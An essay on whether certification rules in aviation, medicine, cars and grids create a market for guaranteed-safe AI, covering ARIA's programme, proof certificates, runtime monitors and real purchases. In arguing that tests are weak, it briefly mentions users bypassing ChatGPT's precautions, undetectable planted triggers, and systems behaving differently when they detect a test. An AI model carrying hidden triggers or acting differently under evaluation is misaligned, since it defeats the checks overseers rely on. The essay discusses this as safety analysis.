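# Do certification rules in safety-critical industries create a market for guaranteed-safe AI?

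## The argument that regulated industries will pay for proof

Guaranteed-safe AI is AI with a mathematical bound on the harm it can do. Engineers already prove properties of small pieces of software and hardware, and advocates hope that AI will make such proofs practical for systems that control physical processes. Most of them want this because they fear what powerful AI may do if nobody can vouch for its behaviour. Some also argue that aircraft makers, hospitals, carmakers and grid operators should be willing to pay for AI with such a bound, because they cannot use AI that fails in unforeseen ways, and that their money should sustain the technology. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, based part of a £59 million programme on this commercial argument.

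The argument depends largely on certification, the decision by a public authority or an accredited body that a firm may sell or operate a product for a stated use. The maker of an airliner or a heart pump must submit evidence of a prescribed kind, which the authority examines before it grants, limits or refuses approval. The commercial argument requires only that the burden of proof lie on the maker and that a product without approval earn nothing in that market, however well it works. The next section covers what particular regulators accept.

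### What the guarantee consists of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A power grid on a hypothetical island can illustrate what each component does. The island has a diesel generator, a wind farm, a battery and a town with a hospital. Every five minutes, an AI system decides how much power the generator and the battery should supply, a job engineers call dispatch. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which sets out ARIA's programme, proposes real-time dispatch as one application. The grid is a typical cyber-physical system, one in which software controls or responds to a physical process.

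The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. For the island, it includes current demand, wind, battery charge and the load on each line, with equations for how these change after the AI acts. It must also represent two kinds of uncertainty. Years of weather records support a probability distribution for the wind. Nobody has a credible probability for how households will respond to a new tariff, so the model includes a range of possible responses, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of pessimism where possible. If the specification concerns injury, the model must cover voltages and also how a blackout would affect the hospital's backup supply and patients on ventilators at home.

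The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Dalrymple's sample specification for ARIA, in slightly simplified notation, is:

P( ∃v ∈ V : Harmed(v, AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴, with ω drawn from Ω

Here ω stands for all the random factors, such as gusts and equipment faults, Ω for the set of possible ω, and V for the people concerned. The condition compares two runs of the world model with the same ω, one with the AI in control and one with the AI doing nothing. The probability that at least one person is harmed in the first run but unharmed in the second must stay below one in ten thousand.

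That line sets no time period for a run. The bound allows roughly a 3.6 per cent chance of such a harm over a year if one run covers a day, but only about 0.01 per cent if one run covers a year. The comparison with inaction matters just as much. On an island with no dispatcher, the lights would soon go out, so many victims of the AI's mistakes would have suffered anyway and would not be counted. A sensible specification would compare the AI with the dispatch rules that the island uses today. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an example, but a buyer or regulator would have to settle the period and the baseline before the number meant anything.

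The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Traditional formal verification does this by proving that a design or program has a stated property in every case its model covers, where a test covers only the cases somebody tried. One kind of proof, leaving aside the comparison with the second run, would go like this on the island. A computer searches for a function that gives every state of the grid a danger score, subject to four conditions:

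- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in any state where someone comes to harm.
- With the AI in control, the expected score at the next step never exceeds the present score, whatever values the unknowns take within their ranges.
- The score at the start is below 10⁻⁴.

If all four hold, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is below 10⁻⁴. Finding such a function may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is usually far easier. The function and the proof that it meets the conditions together form a proof certificate, which a simple, trusted program can check. An untrusted AI system can therefore do the search. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann grants that an explicit proof for a neural network controlling a power grid may be infeasible, and is more hopeful about certificates that are themselves trained networks.

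Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed" to cover more than proof. The term also includes estimates of the bound that converge on the right answer as computing time grows. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and expect strong guarantees only at level 8 or above. A buyer would want to know which level a seller was offering.

Any such guarantee also depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The island's AI acts 288 times a day. If ε is one in a million, the allowance for model error is almost three in ten thousand per day, nearly three times the harm the specification permits if its limit is read as daily. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the model should include its own uncertainty. They add that every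 method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also recommend a runtime monitor, which watches the system in operation and hands control to a simpler backup when the assumptions fail. On the island, the backup could be the old dispatch rules. ARIA uses the term "gatekeeper" for a safeguard that lets an AI system act only within verified limits.

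### From safety evidence to sales

The commercial argument has four links, which advocates have made in different documents and with different emphasis.

1. Regulated, safety-critical sectors demand strong evidence of safety.
2. Testing alone cannot supply that evidence for advanced AI.
3. A mathematical proof can supply it, and regulators and buyers will count it.
4. The resulting sales sustain products that can compete with AI that has no such proof.

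The later sections test these links against the rules, the purchases and the pace of frontier AI. Hardly anyone disputes that these sectors demand strong evidence. That evidence need not be mathematical, so much depends on how the argument gets from a demand for strong evidence to a demand for proof.

One argument against relying on tests is that adversaries can find failures that testers miss. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that testers have no practical way to detect. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple adds that a strong amateur beat Go programs stronger than any human player because the programs failed to recognise when a ring-shaped group of their own stones was about to be captured. He concludes that empirical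 testing will be too unreliable for certification. Conditions also change. People may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and a record of safe miles would then no longer reflect current road conditions.

The same point holds for the island even without an adversary. An operator relying on field trials alone would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without harm to show with 95 per cent confidence that the daily chance of harm is below 10⁻⁴. Simulation would shorten the wait, but a simulator is itself a world model and needs the same scrutiny.

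Proofs are most feasible where an AI system is narrow and its surroundings are well understood. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing safety specifications is routine for automated controllers and gets harder as the setting becomes more open-ended. This is in some tension with the argument for proof, because tests look weakest where a system is general, faces opponents and may behave differently when it detects a test. An island dispatcher is a good candidate for proof, but for much the same reasons conventional engineering may already serve it tolerably well.

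Even if a proof establishes that a system is safe, a regulator may not accept it as evidence for certification. Regulators give certification credit when they accept one kind of evidence, such as a proof, in place of another, such as a set of tests. If the regulator gives no credit for the proof and the vendor must still run all the tests, the proof adds to the vendor's costs without increasing sales, unless customers want it anyway.

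The main argument about competition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concerns cost. Thorough testing may cost about as much for each new AI system as it did for the last, but specifications and verification methods should be reusable, which would make each new system cheaper to check. This is plausible for successive controllers on one grid, but less so for a vendor who has to model a new hospital or factory each time. Competing systems are also improving, including general-purpose frontier models, which are the most capable AI models of their time and are built for many tasks rather than one regulated use.

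### Demand under existing rules and demand under new ones

People who repeat this argument often conflate two claims. The first is that existing rules already create a demand that guaranteed-safe AI could meet. The second is that governments should create that demand by passing new rules that require quantitative guarantees. A vendor can test the first claim by looking for customers. The new rules depend on legislators, and requiring guarantees would also shut out competitors that can't provide them. Evidence that a mandate would produce sales therefore doesn't show that demand exists under current rules.

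Dalrymple and colleagues mainly propose new rules. They cite the rigorous certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices as a precedent, and argue that AI systems that are at least as safety-critical should have to meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to show that their systems meet those standards once the systems pass some threshold of risk or capability. The paper's team expects near-term value from modest products, such as machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, but does not claim that any existing regulator favours AI that comes with a proof.

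Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go much further. They would require developers of potentially harmful AI systems to prove before deployment that the systems meet agreed safety standards, and require makers of powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code carrying such a proof. They expect these rules to give companies a reason to invest heavily in AI safety, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for clinical trials. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. The drug comparison shows that requiring companies to demonstrate safety before sale can lead them to spend heavily on doing so. But clinical trials are tests, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that companies will spend the money on mathematical proof.

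Others would require developers to demonstrate safety without insisting on proof. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, expects tiered requirements to push companies to innovate.

ARIA based its applications plan on customers who already wanted AI but could not yet rely on it, and it asked for no new law. Strictly, this was a claim about unmet demand rather than certification rules, though the two overlap where the obstacle is getting a regulator's approval. ARIA also had a larger ambition. According to Ammann, the original thesis was that economic success under mathematical guarantees would help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

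### ARIA's plan for applications

Dalrymple organised the programme around three sceptical claims that he hoped to refute. One was that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Another was that training an AI system to satisfy such a specification would not be economically competitive. The applications part of the programme addressed the third, that nobody would use such systems even if they existed, because the economy would adopt only mainstream AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals of 7 August, restated this third claim as the view that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI.

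The call listed seven criteria for a domain suited to an early demonstration:

- scalability, meaning that the same problem comes in many sizes, as it does from an island to a national grid;
- known in principle, so that the difficulty is the number of moving parts and not an open scientific question;
- predictable in principle, so that small errors in the starting measurements do not swamp the forecast;
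- need for high trust;
- absence of bias in the data, or a plan for dealing with it;
- large-scale relevance, which the call put at billions of pounds in total value;
- an existing predictor or controller to compare the new one with.

The market argument rests on the "need for high trust" criterion, which covers safety-critical or mission-critical work where AI faces "serious barriers to adoption due to lack of reliability" that ARIA's methods could directly address. This is a sensible filter for proposals but weak evidence of demand, since applicants had every reason to describe their field in those terms. One winning team did so almost word for word. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), its SAGEflex project on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries began from the view that a lack of safety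 guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn to make local decisions that work together. The researchers know the field and may well be right, but they are would-be suppliers, and an order from a grid operator would be better evidence of demand.

ARIA's example domains went well beyond regulated safety. They included power dispatch, railway signals, medical device control and aircraft flight dynamics, but also delivery routing, construction scheduling and personalised school curricula, where the obstacle is more often a customer's caution than a missing certificate. Weather prediction was also included, though it fits poorly with the requirement of predictability. ARIA's favourite example was the electricity grid. Its *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing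 Britain's grid in 2022/3 at £7 billion, so even a small improvement would save a great deal. ARIA left out verified software because the AI community already thought it possible and valuable.

ARIA planned to spend the money in two phases. The first offered £5.4 million for about ten teams to run pilots of 12 to 15 months, and nine teams received funding. ARIA invited product developers and organisations that might use their products, and asked them to establish what customers needed, collect data, write test problems and find a credible route to deployment. The second phase would have paid two to four teams to build a proof of concept and then a deployable product. The call lists the budget for this phase as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. Together the two phases come to a little under a quarter of the £59 million. ARIA has since cancelled the second phase for cyber-physical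 applications as part of a wider change of direction, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*.

The stretch goal was for one operator to be using a safeguarded system in practical operation by 2028, in a setting where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. This would have disproved the claim that nobody would use guaranteed-safe AI. It would have been weaker evidence of a market, because one operator's use of a system it helped design at public expense does not show what other customers would pay for it.

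## What certification rules accept as evidence of safety

Aviation authorities expect the probability of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to stay below about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Manufacturers cannot show this by testing alone. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of t hours without one is e^(−λt). To show with 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failure. That takes −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁹, or about 3 × 10⁹ hours, which is about 340,000 years for one unit.

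In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a practical way to show that software meets such low failure rates and found none. With a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for the first failure was 114 years even with 10,000 copies running at once. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find bugs did not help either. For one experimental program, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this gives tiny failure rates only if the versions fail independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent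 versions would.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer with no prior knowledge who sees 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free. They did not think a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour was absurd, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

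How much this favours proof over testing depends on how rare failures must be. US roads see roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so showing that a self-driving car does at least as well takes about 250 million miles without a death. A fleet of 2,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in two years, though a major software update could restart the count. For software that reads medical scans, where error rates are several per cent, a study of a thousand cases is often enough. The claim that testing cannot supply the evidence is therefore strongest for very rare failures and much weaker for many of the products that advocates have in mind.

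### What a proof adds when the model may be wrong

Let b be the proven bound on the probability of harm if the world model is right, and q the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then:

P(harm) ≤ b + q

Suppose a vendor proves a bound of 10⁻⁹ per operation, and an assessor is 99.9 per cent confident in the model. Adding the remaining doubt, a q of 10⁻³, to the bound gives 0.001000001, so the vendor can claim only about 10⁻³. Tightening the proof to 10⁻¹² would improve the claim by about one part in a million. If something is missing from the model, it is probably missing for every operation, so this q does not mean that one operation in a thousand goes wrong.

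The vendor can support a stronger claim with evidence about what happens when the model fails. If a backup then limits the probability of harm to r, the total falls to about b + qr. With r at 10⁻⁴, the claim becomes about 10⁻⁷, but supporting that value of r by testing takes about 30,000 trials without harm, in conditions that the model does not cover and that are hard to create deliberately.

Littlewood and Strigini saw this as the more fundamental of two problems with proof, the other being mistakes in the proofs themselves. A structural engineer who distrusts a model can design for a heavier load, but software often has no equivalent of load. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but did not yet do so for any. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that tools for proof had improved, but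 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such figures, an assessor has little basis for choosing 99.9 per cent confidence in a proof over 99 per cent, and that choice changes the total claim tenfold.

Simulated tests share this weakness, but a test on the real machine exercises whatever the model omitted, so a regulator has good reason to want one alongside any proof.

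### Aviation

Software cannot be tested to 10⁻⁹, so aviation authorities apply that figure only to hardware failures and judge software by how the maker developed and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes it as accepted by both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The standard has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At higher levels the maker must meet more objectives, such as tracing each requirement to code and showing that tests exercise all of the code.

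Decades ago, regulators chose a third option besides testing to the target and proving it, which was to certify without demonstrating that the target had been met. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the authorities demanded a very low probability of failure and then accepted evidence that could not establish it. They also observed that defenders of the standard had begun to use the same arithmetic to argue that, because nobody can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, certifying without a demonstration must be right.

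Aviation regulators give certification credit for formal proofs about conventional software. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, sets out how a maker may use formal analysis in place of particular reviews and tests. The maker must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and must justify every assumption. The maker must still run some tests on the actual flight computer. DO-333 is voluntary, so a maker can instead certify the same software to the same level by testing and review.

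Machine learning fits DO-178C badly. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that nobody can trace a requirement to a particular weight in a neural network. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise is also pointless, because a single input exercises every neuron to some degree. Formal proof is difficult for a related reason, which is that it needs a stated requirement. Engineers can write one for a network that imitates an existing collision-avoidance table, but they have no formula for what a runway looks like.

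EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which extends the checks on development to the training data and the trained model. Its most quantitative requirement is a bound on how much worse a model may perform in service than in development. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, gives a standard formula for such a bound, based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a type of model can fit. For a model with a VC dimension of one million, trained on ten million examples, the formula gives a bound of about 55 percentage points, so a model with a 1 per cent error rate in development might have a 56 per cent error rate in service. Reducing the bound to one point would take more than 100 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that the bounds for large models are often too loose to use, and suggests using bounds from a large separate test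 set instead, which depend on the number of test examples.

In the same guidance, EASA describes formal methods as a promising way to show that a model is robust in adverse conditions, but judges existing methods to be limited to local evaluations. A local proof might show that no small change to one particular camera image alters the network's answer, but it would not cover any other image. EASA had already studied formal methods with the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, in a project described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to Cofer (2023), Collins proposed formal methods in the project as a way to meet several key objectives, and tried them on software that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment.

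EASA's guidance also covers a problem similar to the world-model problem. Some makers train a fast network to stand in for a slow physics simulation. EASA tells them to document how accurate the simulation itself is and to deal with the extra uncertainty the network adds. A vendor of guaranteed-safe AI should expect similar questions about its world model.

For now, EASA will not consider machine learning in components at levels A and B, the two most critical, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Failures must be rarest at these levels, and a proof would be worth most there. EASA intends to revisit the limit as assurance techniques improve, which is probably aviation's best support for the commercial argument. If a proof could open levels A and B to machine learning, a supplier would have something to sell that its competitors lacked, but EASA has not promised that a proof would do so.

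The FAA has no general rules for machine learning and agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed. For a Collins network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, the applicant described the network's design, operating limits, training data and test results. The FAA has also told industry that it wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error and how far its output shifts when an input changes slightly. Formal tools can sometimes bound that shift, so the American approach may give proof a larger role than one centred on the development process would.

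Neither authority has a finished standard to cite. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing one under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. It will cover only levels C and D at first, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides from August 2025, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

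The European rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI based on its 2024 guidance, as set out in the terms of reference in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. It also reported that a second proposal would adapt the specifications to each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a new draft of its guidance, which extends it to cover reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

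### Medical devices

Most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The maker usually submits laboratory tests and records of software checks, and sometimes clinical data. The highest-risk devices, such as implanted heart pumps, need full approval, which generally requires clinical trials.

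The FDA does not require a mathematical proof on either route. A maker may submit one as part of its software checks, but there is no counterpart to DO-333 specifying which tests the proof would replace. Clearance by comparison also gives makers little reason to improve on the older device. Two insulin pumps that match one already on sale can both get clearance, even if only one has a proof, which adds to its development cost.

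The FDA's guidance on planned changes, finalised in December 2024, offers a better opening for automatic proofs. Ordinarily, a maker that significantly changes a cleared device needs another review. Under a "predetermined change control plan", the maker describes in advance what it will change in an AI model, how it will test each change and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it. The guidance centres on performance tests with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. A maker could propose an automatic proof as one of those criteria, so that every retrained model had to pass the verifier before release. This would fit Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that specifications and verification methods are reusable, but the FDA would still have to accept the proof in place of some of the tests.

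Since 2014 the FDA has recommended a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, for infusion pumps. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace this kind of argument to the British nuclear industry of 1965. A proof fits easily into a safety case, but only as one piece of evidence. Feakins and colleagues stress that a good safety case covers a system from design to retirement, and a certificate produced just before release provides little evidence about maintenance, training or what happens after an incident.

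### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, sorts hazards into four levels, from A to D (the most demanding). At level D, it sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour. For software, it grades methods by how strongly it recommends them, rather than setting a target failure rate. For checking individual units of software at levels C and D, it rates formal verification "recommended" and inspection "highly recommended".

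The standard is derived from IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems that has a similar tension between numerical targets and recommended methods. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on how reliable a system is when its maker has followed the practices for a given level.

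Rules for self-driving cars rely more on safety cases. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, lists the topics a safety case must address and largely leaves the choice of evidence to the developer. The draft global regulation on automated driving that a UN working party endorsed in January 2026 combines a safety case with an audit of the maker's safety management, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. A proof could support the safety case under either document, but neither requires one.

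Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. Careful and competent drivers are safer than average, so showing that a vehicle matches them takes more than the 250 million miles cited above, but a large fleet could still drive enough. A developer with such a fleet can therefore use driving data instead of proof to show safety, an option aircraft makers don't have.

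### Power grids

Regulators do not generally certify the dispatch software for electricity grids, ARIA's favourite example. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the organisations that run the grid. Operators must, for instance, keep frequency within limits and assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes. Penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The corporation certifies control-room staff and the organisations that employ them, but lets the operator choose its dispatch program. Britain similarly holds its system operator to licence conditions and a security standard. Equipment such as solar inverters, however, must pass standardised tests before connection.

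An operator therefore needs no certificate to let an AI system dispatch power, but it does need confidence that the system will not cause a blackout for which the operator would have to answer. A proof might provide some of that confidence, but so might running the AI beside the existing software for a year, or a rule that rejects any dispatch order outside safe limits. The grid is an awkward case for the commercial argument because no regulator blocks a sale or gives the buyer a reason to prefer a proof to cheaper reassurance.

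### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across these industries. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent assessment under EU law, or is itself such a product. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their data, keep logs and technical records, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for regulated products. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to delay them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

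As enacted, the duties apply directly to medical devices. They apply indirectly to aircraft and cars, because the Act requires the EU to take them into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA's current rulemaking follows from that requirement. It is less clear how the duties apply to power grids. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but its preamble describes these as systems that protect infrastructure or people and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. That description might cover a gatekeeper added to make an AI dispatcher safe, but not the dispatcher itself.

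The Act does not require a proof. The closest it comes to a quantitative guarantee is requiring that high-risk systems be tested against "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and appropriate to the intended purpose. It gives no figures for these thresholds.

### Whether regulators might demand numbers

Advocates can reply that all these rules were written for older technology and that governments can change them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that once developers have to supply quantitative assessments, society could limit how many accidents of each size it will accept per year, which engineers call a societal risk curve. Nuclear power is a precedent for setting numerical targets even for systems that depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in 10⁹,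 a hundred times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B about 20 years earlier. They were discouraged because the ability to check such claims had not improved to match.

Regulators show some signs of moving towards numerical criteria for AI, chiefly EASA's request for performance bounds, the FAA's interest in measured error and the thresholds in the AI Act. Testing could satisfy all three, at least in principle. EASA (2026), in a September paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, listed questions a regulator might put to an applicant about validation evidence, data, robustness and monitoring in service. The list does not include a request for a proof. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, writes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools or methods would satisfy EASA's objectives. Formal methods therefore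 remain an option, with the same regulatory status as any other method.

Even a strict numerical rule would help companies that sell safety proofs only in some markets. A carmaker could use fleet records to show that it meets a limit on deaths per mile. Proof would have the advantage where the limit is too low to verify by testing, as in flight control. But the regulator would then also have to decide how far to trust the world model behind the proof, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ leaves almost no room for doubt about that model.

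## What regulated buyers have bought so far

None of these regulators requires a mathematical proof, so a market for guaranteed-safe AI depends largely on buyers who want a proof anyway. Some transport and aircraft companies have used proofs for conventional code for decades, but buyers of learned systems have mostly accepted test results instead.

### Proofs in trains and aircraft

The best-known example is line 14 of the Paris metro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. RATP, the city's transport operator, bought the control system from Matra Transport International, which wrote the safety-critical software with the B method. An engineer using B starts from a mathematical model of what the software must guarantee, for instance that two trains never occupy the same section of track. The engineer then adds detail in stages until a tool can translate the model into code.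 Each stage produces statements called proof obligations, and proving them shows that the more detailed model keeps the guarantees of the one before.

According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), Matra wrote more than 110,000 lines of B models and generated 86,000 lines of Ada code from them. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, reports 27,800 proof obligations. Software proved most of them automatically. People had to guide the other 8.1 per cent, about 2,250 proofs, which took 7.1 person-months, or roughly 15 proofs per working day. That is a modest amount of work for a metro line, but the figure excludes the time spent writing the models and doesn't show what conventional development would have cost.

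*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* reports that nobody found a bug in the software after the proofs, whether in functional validation, integration, on-site tests or service. That account comes from the website of Atelier B, the tool that supports the method, so it is partly advertising. But the customer, RATP, also praised the software. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) quotes RATP's Claude Hennebert, who said in 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time". Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, but line 14 is at least one favourable case.

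The proofs covered only the properties that mattered for safety, and they did not replace those three rounds of tests. Matra also ran the software on a specially coded processor that detects hardware faults, which no proof about source code can rule out.

*25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) traces RATP's interest in formal methods to SACEM, a train-control system for the RER A commuter line with more than 60,000 lines of code. Doubts about the software's safety arose before SACEM entered service, and engineers modelled the finished code in a formal notation. RATP later promoted the B method and bought it again. CLEARSY, which makes Atelier B, describes a 2009 project to automate line 1, for which Siemens developed the control system in B and CLEARSY reread the models and code as a second check. These repeat purchases are good evidence that a buyer will pay for proof. But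 RATP was an unusual customer because it had its own specialists in software safety, and few hospitals could judge a proof certificate so well.

Airbus has used proof to check for errors and to replace tests. In 2003 a French research tool called Astrée analysed the A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of code, in an hour and 20 minutes. It proved that the program was free of certain run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. This result was fairly narrow, because a program with no run-time errors can still control an aircraft incorrectly. For some A380 software, Airbus also used proofs in place of unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. This is the clearest case of proof saving a manufacturer money. Engineers from Airbus, Dassault and their research partners wrote in 2013 that proof had been a cost-effective alternative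 to testing.

Both companies applied proof to code that engineers had written to stated requirements. Researchers have made some progress in applying proof to learned systems. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype neural networks that imitated a collision-avoidance table for drones, but each network had only 300 neurons. There appears to be no public record of a regulated buyer paying for a safety proof of a whole learned system, or for a learned controller behind a runtime monitor with a proven bound on harm.

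### Learned systems that buyers accepted without proof

Hospitals are among the largest regulated buyers of AI. By December 2025 the FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had passed 1,300, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. Only 22 had support from a randomised trial. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43 per cent of which came within a year of authorisation. These figures are a reason to want better evidence, but they also show that hospitals and the FDA have accepted AI on much less than a proof.

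Most of these devices help a doctor who makes the final decision, but a few work alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. The main evidence was a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, in which the software identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease. It missed the other 12.6 per cent, and an error rate that high is easy to measure, so a proof would have added little.

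Robotaxis are a harder case for the commercial argument, because they act on their own and can kill people. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that Waymo's vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 39 to 99 per cent. By September 2025 the vehicles had covered 127 million driverless miles, and Waymo put the reduction at about 90 per cent.

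The first of those records is weak evidence about deaths alone. At the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a record of no deaths would have been unremarkable. A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. Checking the software against a formal specification that included the school-bus rule might have caught the fault before the cars were on the road, but only if the cars could reliably recognise a school bus. Passengers and state regulators nevertheless accepted the service.

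Weather forecasting was one of ARIA's candidate domains, and the buyer there based its decision on measured accuracy. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in November 2026 that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported that through 6 September of the 2026 season the model had predicted storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. Forecasters can check each prediction against the storm within days, and they still issue the official forecast. A proof would be hard to produce and would add little to what forecasters learn from the model's record.

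General-purpose models have also entered clinics, mostly as advisers. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used an OpenAI model in 2025 to check clinicians' notes and warn of possible mistakes. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, Penda and OpenAI found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for hospitals in January 2026, with HCA Healthcare and Cedars-Sinai among the first users. In the United States, software that advises clinicians often falls outside device regulation if they can independently review the basis for its advice, so a vendor can avoid the burden of proof by leaving the decision to a person.

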